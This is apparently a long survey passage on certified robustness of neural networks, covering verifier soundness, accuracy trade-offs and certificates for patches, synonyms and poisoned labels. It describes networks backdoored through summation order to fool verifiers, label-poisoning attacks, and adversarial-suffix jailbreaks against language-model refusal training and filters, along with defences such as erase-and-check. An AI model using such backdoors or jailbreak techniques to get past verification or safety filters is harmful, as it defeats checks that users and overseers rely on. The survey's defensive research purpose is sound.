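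Developers often don't know the order in which their network will add numbers. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units that work in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. It can even change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues hid sums of this kind in a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. When a sum differed from the expected total, it switched on a hidden mechanism that changed the network's answers, and accuracy fell to 0.11%. They made three such networks and ran each in all eight combinations of two software libraries, two types of processor, and batches of one or ten images. With one library on a graphics processor, one network got nearly every image wrong when it processed them one at a time, but got 98.11% right in batches of ten.

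They then ran eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations, on 100 test images. A verifier passed if it refused to certify any answer from the altered network:

| Network | Settings that triggered wrong answers (of 8) | Verifier configurations that passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 5 | 10 |
| Order2 | 1 | 4 |
| Order3 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight settings triggered Order3, because it responds to so few orders. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, since nobody can list all the orders a complex system might use. They also built networks that gave wrong answers only in single precision or only in double precision. They tested each verifier on the network that behaved normally at that verifier's own precision, and every verifier failed.

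These hidden mechanisms require an attacker who designs or modifies the network, so the risk is greater for a company that downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether it is safe. A company that trains its own network mostly faces ordinary rounding differences, which are tiny compared with most margins but can matter for inputs close to the point where the answer changes. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reordering the operations was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

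Outward rounding can be practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network, and that order never changes. Otherwise the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard, and prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not solve it.

Another solution is to change the network's arithmetic so that every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step. The computer can then add whole numbers, and their sum is the same in any order as long as it doesn't exceed the largest number the format can hold. Jia and Rinard recommended such networks in 2020, but noted that researchers had done much less work on making them robust than on making ordinary networks robust.

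### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

Bugs in a verifier can also produce false proofs, and these may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. At the 2023 verification competition, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of problems about image transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

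In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made false proofs easier to detect by planting counterexamples in advance. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin, and used adversarial training to make them robust to most other changes. They then discarded every planted counterexample that a strong attack algorithm could find, which left 206. A verifier that claims a proof in any of these cases must be wrong.

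The test revealed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues mixed problems that had planted counterexamples with ordinary ones so that developers could not assume every problem had a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version for the 2025 competition in which every problem has one. Kaulen and colleagues write that any claimed proof on that version probably indicates a bug.

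### Certifiers with verified code

Planted counterexamples can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) therefore proved that their certifier's code is correct. They started from a 2021 Lipschitz method whose original program had three flaws.

One was a bug in the calculation of Lipschitz constants. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. These changes cancel out, but after enough repetitions the program calculated a constant that was far too small, so it certified more than 98% of the digits at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 certified images, out of 10,000 in the test set.

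Another bug made the program certify, at every budget, any answer for which all the classes had the same score, even though the smallest change can break a tie. The remaining flaw came from rounding, which could reduce the calculated constant to zero when a network had very small weights.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what the code must achieve, and Dafny checks a proof that it does so for every possible input. They required the certifier to approve an answer only if no change within the budget can alter it.

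The certifier first calculates, for each pair of classes, a limit on how fast the difference between their scores can change. This can take a long time, but it happens only once. The certifier then checks each answer by comparing the differences in score with these limits. The program uses exact fractions, so it never rounds.

Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They therefore chose a Lipschitz method, whose check is short, and limited their certifier to networks of fully connected layers with ReLU. Verifying a large branch-and-bound program would be much harder.

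Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. Their proof describes the network in exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. The proof therefore rules out the three flaws in the earlier program but does not provide practical soundness in the sense of Szász and colleagues, which would also require a proof about the deployed network's arithmetic.

For certification more generally, Cullen's group recommend following the example of OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy. Its contributors maintain a shared library and check both the code and the proofs behind it. Differential privacy researchers had also found that rounding could undermine guarantees that were correct in theory.

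## How much robustness can be proved, and what it costs in accuracy

Even if every certificate is correct, a classifier may have certificates for too few images to be useful, or the training that makes them possible may cause it to misclassify more unaltered images. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 budget of 127/255 (about 0.5). In 2022 Carlini and colleagues certified 71% at nearly the same budget. The figures are much lower for larger budgets and for the ℓ∞ norm, and certified networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones.

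### Current results

Most published results concern ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. In the table below, the LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing figures from Carlini and colleagues. SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, is built so that no layer can enlarge an ℓ∞ change. De Palma and colleagues introduced MTL-IBP, the mixture of adversarial training and interval bounds, in 2023.

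Two adversarially trained networks, neither proved robust, provide a comparison. One comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) and the other from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still listed the second as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10.

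Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it provably labels correctly under every attack in a given class. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the attacks actually tried, without a proof that covers the rest.

| Test set | Norm and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust share | Evidence |
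|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 91% | 66% | Proof, 99.9% confidence |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Adversarial training (2023) | 96% | 85% | Attacks only |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet (2022) | 55% | 40% | Proof |
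| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | MTL-IBP (2023) | 53% | 35% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training (2024) | 94% | 74% | Attacks only |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 83% | 71% | Proof, 99.9% confidence |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 77% | 54% | Proof, 99.9% confidence |

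The same ℓ2 budget allows a much smaller change per pixel on a large photograph than on a small one. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 equally across them can change each by only 0.09 of a brightness level, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet at a budget of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, but it needs about 10,000 runs of two large networks for each certificate, while LipNeXt needs one run of one network. For smoothing, Carlini and colleagues also used a classifier pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs, whereas LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone. Hu and colleagues say the computation required has limited most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer. With 1,000 images, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

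The two ImageNet smoothing results come from classifiers that use different amounts of noise, so no single classifier achieves both. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of an image, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.95, so this classifier can't certify any image at a budget of 1. Doubling σ makes larger radii possible but lowers clean accuracy from 83% to 77%.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) try to avoid this compromise by choosing σ separately for each image. A second smoothed network chooses σ, and its own certificate guarantees that the choice stays the same within a certain distance of the image. If σ stays the same within a distance of 0.9 and the answer within 1.2, the system certifies a radius of 0.9. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii between 0.5 and 1 was 15.6%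 to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. A relative gain of 20% would raise a score from 40% to 48%.

### The gap between proofs and attacks

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network keeps 74% accuracy under attack, while SortNet has 40% certified accuracy. Better attacks on the first network or better proofs for SortNet could close part of this 34-point gap. The rest would reflect a real difference between the two networks.

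If the 74% is genuine, at least 19 points of the gap are a real difference that better proofs could not remove, because SortNet gets only 55% of unaltered images right and its certified accuracy cannot exceed that. Better proofs would also add little for MTL-IBP networks. In Kaulen's 60,000 runs, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the cases undecided, so settling them all would raise the average certified accuracy by at most 5 points. These networks have low certified accuracy mainly because training for certificates made them less accurate.

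The limits of verifiers matter more for the adversarially trained network. Fast verifiers certify very little on such networks, and complete ones cannot finish on a network this large, so nobody knows how much of the 74% is provable in principle.

The figure could also fall as attacks improve, though results for adversarial training have been fairly stable. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for an adversarially trained network in 2018. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack algorithms that Croce and Hein published in 2020, lowered this to about 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues used AutoAttack for their result.

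The gap between adversarial training and smoothing is narrower for ℓ2 budgets, at 19 points on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues tested how imprecise smoothing certificates are by attacking their own smoothed classifier on ImageNet. Changes 1.5 times the certified radius succeeded in 17% of cases, and changes twice the radius succeeded in 53%. So for about half of those images, the certified radius was at least half the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

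Proofs come closer still at a budget of 36/255, where LipNeXt has 81.7% certified accuracy. The network that keeps 85% accuracy at 0.5 must keep at least 85% against these smaller changes. But 36/255 is a small budget even for CIFAR-10, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy drops by 26 points when the budget triples.

### Whether robustness has to reduce accuracy

Developers can often raise certified accuracy by accepting lower clean accuracy. AOL, an older Lipschitz network, gets 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right and certifies 49.0% at 108/255. A LipNeXt trained on the same images gets 85.0% right but certifies 43.3%. Brau and colleagues describe two settings of the training loss that control this balance. One is how far the right class must outscore the others. The other, called temperature, can raise certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

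Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that on some tasks no classifier can avoid a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They construct a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. For example, there could be 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

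1. A classifier can average the weak features. The average is 0.03 times the label, and averaging reduces the noise to 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.
2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 moves every weak feature by 0.06 away from the label. The average is now −0.03 times the label, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time.
3. Another classifier uses only the strong feature. A change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, so this classifier is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

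To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier must use the weak features to correctly label some inputs whose strong feature is misleading. But the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs.

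Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) doubt that real images are like the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the same input can occur with either label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. They prove that when classes are this far apart, some function is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, as Mangal and colleagues also argue.

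The measurements support this view for the images in the datasets, but they are weaker evidence for all realistic images. Fifty thousand pictures in a space of 3,072 dimensions will usually be far apart, even if their classes meet somewhere. A larger collection would contain closer pairs, including blurred pictures whose labels people disagree about.

Bartoldson and colleagues found some evidence that the budget of 8/255 is too large for certain images. They showed people altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks also levels off near 90%. They attribute this to changes that make an image no longer match its original label. A classifier that kept its original answer for those images would be wrong.

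### From a function that exists to a network that computes it

Even if the classes are separated and an accurate, robust function exists, developers still need a network that can represent it and a training procedure that can find it.

Brau and colleagues review proofs that certain networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with the same constant as closely as one likes. One design sorts small groups of numbers instead of applying ReLU. Another keeps ReLU but adds each layer's input to its output. The proofs cover functions with a single output, which is enough to separate two classes. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs. The proofs also don't provide a way to choose the weights.

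The proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists uses a function that compares an input's distances to all realistic inputs of each class, but a developer has only a training set. Using the training images instead gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a new image to the class of the most similar training image. This classifier is accurate and robust around the training images, but it gets less than 40% of new CIFAR-10 images right, because two pictures of cats can differ in most of their pixels.

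Robustness can also take more data to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. A robust classifier for the task exists, but a small training set doesn't contain enough information to identify it.

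Experiments with certified networks also suggest that a shortage of training data limits certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. If that trend continued, ten times as many images would raise it by roughly 17%. Labelled photographs are scarce, so developers generate extra images with diffusion models. When Hu and colleagues did this for a LipNeXt with 256 million weights, certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%, and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%.

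Without the generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but less so on new ones.

Adversarial training also needs a lot of data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. They estimate that this accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

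Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but no algorithm from a broad family can find it in a reasonable time. The tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way.

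Yang and colleagues blame current training methods. The networks they trained either changed their answers too abruptly between nearby inputs or did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the second problem. The separation of the classes is a reason to keep looking for better methods, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one.

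### What the limits theorems assume

Several theorems and large experiments set limits on what particular methods can prove. Each depends on assumptions that another method may avoid.

**Linear bounds.** Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied verifiers that replace each ReLU separately with a simpler shape. Calculating the best bound any such verifier could achieve took more than 22 years of processor time, and even this bound left most of the gap between existing verifiers and attacks open. Likewise, the small network from the section on calculated bounds is robust, but no choice of lines proves it. The barrier applies only to verifiers that treat neurons one at a time and never split the problem into cases. Branch and bound and cutting planes avoid these restrictions but take more computation.

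In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its answers around those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. For any radius below 1, they can construct a set of points, each at a distance of 2 from its neighbours, that no such network can be proved to classify robustly at that radius using interval arithmetic.

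These results are consistent with an earlier theorem. Baader and Mirman showed in 2019 that every continuous function has a ReLU network that approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds, but their theorem allows a small error, and the network it constructs can be enormous. Interval bounds can therefore be nearly exact on suitable networks, which certified training tries to produce, but they cannot prove everything that is true.

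To cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a smoothing certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 8/255 times the square root of the number of colour values in the image, which is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on ImageNet. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies gives a radius of only 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so ImageNet would require a σ of at least 3.2. Noise that strong would typically change each colour value by more than three times the full range from black to maximum brightness, making the photograph unrecognisable.

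Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the noise in almost every pixel has to grow with the square root of the number of pixels. The proof requires the certificate to hold for every possible base classifier, so a method that used information about a particular network, such as its weights, could in principle avoid the limit.

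*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of networks that fit their training data closely, including some of the random errors in the labels. If such a network has p weights and fits n examples with d values each, the constant is at least about √(nd/p). A small constant therefore requires roughly nd weights, d times as many as a network may need just to fit the examples. The theorem assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs vary in many independent directions.

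CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. For ImageNet, nd is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the number of weights in the largest LipNeXt. These figures are rough guides, because the formula leaves out constant factors and neighbouring pixels in photographs don't vary independently. LipNeXt can keep its Lipschitz constant at 1 with far fewer weights without contradicting the theorem, because it gets many ImageNet photographs wrong.

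Results from larger networks are broadly consistent with the theorem. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 64 million to a billion weights, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 left certified accuracy almost unchanged, at 26.9% and 26.8%. The theorem only rules out networks that are too small, so it doesn't guarantee that a larger one will succeed.

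### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Researchers usually report certified accuracy from only one seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks, differing only in their seeds, on handwritten digits. They stopped training each network at 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, allowing five minutes per image.

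The networks had almost identical clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified shares varied widely. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the average certified share was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detected frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation of the certified share was then 11.8 points at the largest budget and between 4.9 and 6.3 points at the five smaller ones.

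Le and Cao compared these figures with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement was 9.85 points. They conclude that the improvements may be due to lucky random seeds.

The experiment does not support a conclusion that broad, because its networks had only ordinary training. Most of the 11 papers concern networks trained or designed for robustness, which may vary much less. The budgets were also small. Certified training on handwritten digits commonly uses a budget of 0.1 or more, at least 14 times 0.007.

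The differences are also exaggerated because the certified share falls steeply as the budget grows, from an average of 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. If one network's certified radii were all an eighth smaller than another's, its score at 0.007 would equal the other's score at 0.008, so a difference of that size could lower a score from 54% to 22%. The Mars result is weaker evidence, since with ten seeds its 11.8-point improvement was statistically distinguishable from one of 8.5 points but not from one of 9.85.

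Still, the experiment is a good reason to ask for results from several seeds, especially when the claimed improvement is small. On ImageNet at a budget of 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images and the best BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, certifies 40.7%, but nobody has published how much either figure changes with the seed. LipNeXt's eight-point lead over an earlier Lipschitz network at a budget of 1 is more convincing, though it also has no confidence interval.

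A developer who needs only one good network could train ten with different seeds and keep the one with the most certificates. To test whether a network that scores well on some images also scores well on others, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared each network's scores. On the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars pictures, it was as low as 0.31. The developer should therefore choose the network on one set of images and measure its certified accuracy on another. The seed does not affect whether a particular certificate is true.

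### Certified networks for medical images

Medical datasets are often too small to train a certified network from scratch, so a common alternative is to fine-tune a network already trained on ordinary photographs. But ordinary fine-tuning changes the layers' Lipschitz constants, which makes the certificates smaller.

EigenOrbit, a technology company, and dermatologists in Trieste developed a way to adjust a network without changing its Lipschitz constant. According to the company's announcement in Business News This Week, they adapted a BRONet trained on ImageNet to close-up scalp images from 143 patients, to diagnose types of hair loss. Their adapters consist of many small rotations, each of which mixes two numbers by an adjustable angle without changing distances.

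For a layer of 2,048 numbers, each round of mixing needs 1,024 rotations. After 11 rounds, every number can influence every other, since each round doubles how many numbers each one can influence and 2¹¹ is 2,048. This takes 11,264 angles, one per rotation, compared with about 4.2 million weights in a full table.

| Method of adjustment | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 | Certified at ℓ2 108/255 |
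|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| All weights | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

Compared with adjusting all the weights, the rotations lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised certified accuracy at the smaller budget by 28 points. The loss is small, but all three methods started from a certified network, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate an ordinary network would have been on the same images. On ImageNet, the difference in accuracy between ordinary and certified networks is much larger.

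The company cites slight rotations, second photographs and recompression as reasons to want certified diagnoses. The budgets are too small to cover most such changes. Changing every colour value by one level in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is an ℓ2 change of about 1.5, more than ten times the budget of 36/255.

The developers list validation by patient on larger datasets as a next step. Without a split by patient, images of the same person can end up in both the training set and the test set. A network may then do well by recognising features of that patient's scalp, and both its clean and its certified accuracy would be higher on the test set than on new patients.

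## Whether the attacks that matter can be put in a proof

A certificate only helps against attacks in the class it covers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that real attackers seldom have a reason to limit themselves to small changes.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and where the attack would work only if nobody could see the change, but found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen. A spammer writes each message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything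 in front of its camera.

Researchers often motivate their work with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign very slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows signs over.

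Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Most people wouldn't notice if a photograph moved one pixel to the left. But on a 32-by-32 colour image where neighbouring pixels typically differ by 10 brightness levels, this shift is an ℓ2 change of about 554/255, about 15 times the common budget of 36/255.

Attackers can often choose their starting input too, whereas certified accuracy is an average over random inputs. Suppose a filter for banned pictures has a certified accuracy of 45% on such pictures, and a troll who wants to post any one of them picks ten at random. The chance that proofs cover all ten is about 0.03%.

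### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. It remains one against attackers who can make large changes, because they can usually make small ones too.

This shows that the requirement is necessary, but not that it is worth a loss of accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a stop-sign classifier that reads ordinary signs less reliably in order to resist tiny changes. If knocking the sign over is easier than altering its pixels, the more robust classifier hardly makes the junction safer. The requirement is easier to justify for a filter on uploaded files, where the attacker controls every pixel and can try small changes with almost no effort.

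Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. A proof needs an exactly defined set, and "every picture that people would say shows the same thing" is not one. A second network could judge whether two pictures are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate false. Mangal and colleagues therefore see norm budgets as a foundation. Some other kinds of change have exact definitions, and researchers have adapted the methods for norm budgets to them.

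### Rotations and shifts

Rotating a photograph by ten degrees changes most of its pixels, often by a lot, but the angle alone describes the whole change. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that limit the angle instead of the pixel changes, and similar methods for other transformations that a matrix can describe.

Some of these classes are small enough to check completely. If an attacker can shift an image by up to two whole pixels in each direction, there are only 25 possible results, and running the network on all of them shows whether any shift changes its answer. Rotation angles and fractional shifts can take infinitely many values, so a verifier has to calculate bounds on the network's output.

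Suppose a row of three pixels has the values 0, 1 and 0, and an attacker shifts it to the right by t, where t is between 0 and 1 pixel. Neighbouring pixels are blended, so the middle pixel becomes 1 − t and the right one becomes t. Let the network's margin be the sum of these two pixels minus 0.5. The true margin is always 0.5, because the two values add up to 1. Interval bounds treat each pixel separately, so they allow both to be 0 at once and guarantee only a margin of −0.5.

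Splitting the range of t solves the problem. If t is between 0 and 0.25, the middle pixel is at least 0.75 and the right one at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.25. The other three quarters of the range give the same bound, which proves robustness to every shift of up to one pixel. This works well because t is the only number to split. If the attacker can also rotate the image and change its brightness, splitting each of the three numbers into 100 ranges gives a million combinations to check.

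Randomized smoothing can rotate an image by random angles instead of adding random noise to its pixels. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the classifier's votes on the rotated copies split 84% to 16%, the radius formula for Gaussian noise certifies the prediction against rotations of up to 10 degrees, whatever the size of the image. The formula assumes that rotating an image twice is the same as rotating it once by the total angle. This is only approximately true for digital images, because each rotation blends pixels again, so a valid certificate must also account for the difference.

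These certificates cover rotations of the picture itself. Viewing a road sign from the side changes the sign's shape in the picture, and a proof has to cover that change separately.

### Stickers and patches

In a patch attack, the attacker picks a small region anywhere in the image and replaces its pixels with any pattern. This is a reasonable model of a sticker on an object. A 5-by-5-pixel colour patch contains 75 values, each with 256 possible levels, so nobody could try every pattern.

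In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a certificate for patches that works by limiting how much of the image the network sees at a time. For an image 32 pixels wide, it can work as follows:

1. The program blanks out everything except a vertical band four pixels wide, and the network classifies what is left. The program does this for all 32 possible positions of the band. Bands that run over the right edge continue at the left. Each band gives one vote.
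2. A patch five pixels wide can affect only the bands that overlap it. These start at one of the patch's own five columns or at one of the three columns before it, so there are at most eight.
3. At worst, all eight votes switch from the leading class to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two, so the lead falls by at most 16.
4. The answer is therefore safe if the lead is more than 16 votes.

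A vote of 25 to 7 passes because the worst patch would still leave it at 17 to 15, while a vote of 24 to 8 fails because the worst patch could produce a tie. The program counts all 32 votes, so its certificate has no chance of sampling error, unlike a smoothing certificate based on a random sample.

The proof depends on the patch's width, but not on its pattern or height. A patch ten pixels wide can affect 13 bands, so the lead has to be more than 26. With a patch 13 pixels wide, even a unanimous vote isn't enough. A sticker on a road sign takes up more of the image as the car approaches, so a certificate that covers it at 40 metres may not cover it at 20.

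Certification also lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise objects from an eighth of the image. The certificate does not cover a bag over the whole sign, but no classifier could be expected to recognise a sign that is completely covered.

### Word substitutions

Text has no natural equivalent of a slight change in brightness, so researchers often define the attack class by listing the permitted synonyms for each word. Mangal and colleagues cite attacks in which swapping synonyms changes whether a network classifies a review as positive.

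The set of possible word substitutions is finite but can be very large. If each word in a 20-word review has four permitted synonyms, there are 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion. Interval bounds can cover all of them at once. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the verifier finds the lowest and highest value at each position in the lists for a word and its synonyms, then calculates bounds through the network as it would for an image. Another approach repeatedly replaces words with random synonyms and takes the network's most common prediction.

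Deciding which synonyms belong on the list is harder. "Ill" is a synonym of "sick" in a doctor's report, but not in a review that praises a sick guitar solo. If the list includes the pair, a certified model must give the same answer for some sentences that mean different things. If the list is short, an attacker can use a word that isn't on it or rewrite the whole sentence. A proof of robustness to synonyms therefore covers only the substitutions on a list that somebody made by judging which words mean the same thing.

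### Altered training labels

Attackers can also change the labels of some training examples before the network is trained. The attack class is then defined by how many labels they can change, for example any nine of the 50,000.

Levine and Feizi also proposed a certificate against attacks on training data. The developer divides the examples into, say, 50 groups, using a rule that ignores the labels, and trains a separate network on each group. The networks then vote on each new input. A changed label can affect only the network trained on its group, so it can switch at most one vote and reduce the lead by at most two. If the vote is 35 to 15, the lead is 20, so nine changed labels cannot alter the answer, though ten could produce a tie.

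The certificate holds even if the attacker chooses the labels after studying the whole system. The random choices in training have to be fixed in advance, since otherwise changing a label in one group might also change how the other networks turn out. The main drawback is that each network learns from only a fiftieth of the data. With fewer groups, the networks would be more accurate, but there would be fewer votes, so the largest possible lead would be smaller.

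The budget may also be too small. Nine labels are 0.018% of 50,000, and someone who controls a popular source of training data could change many more. But changed labels can be counted exactly, while similarity of meaning can't be measured exactly, so a developer who can limit how many labels one supplier provides can justify a budget.

### Text added to a prompt

Language models generate text in response to a prompt. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and often add a filter that checks prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these protections. Recent defences supported only by tests have again fared badly. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack that left most of the non-random defences they tried with almost no robustness.

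Many automated attacks add a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request. The string can be longer than the request, so a proof that covers only small changes doesn't help. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first method with a certificate against such attacks.

The method works in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. Suppose the attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The program runs a filter on the whole prompt, then erases the last token and runs the filter again, repeating this until it has erased 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 texts, the program blocks the prompt. One of the 21 is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, nothing the attacker adds within the limit can get the prompt through.

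The proof doesn't require the filter to be robust, because even if the added text fools the filter on the full prompt, the program also checks the version without it. The filter does have to recognise the original request, so the certified detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller network that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

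An attacker who can choose the request may look for one that the filter misses even with nothing added. The 100% also applies only to requests like those in the test set. A reworded request counts as a new original, and the certificate covers it only if the filter recognises that wording too.

The certificate covers only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged every prompt would score 100%. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested safe prompts. When it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the program correctly passed 97% of them with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

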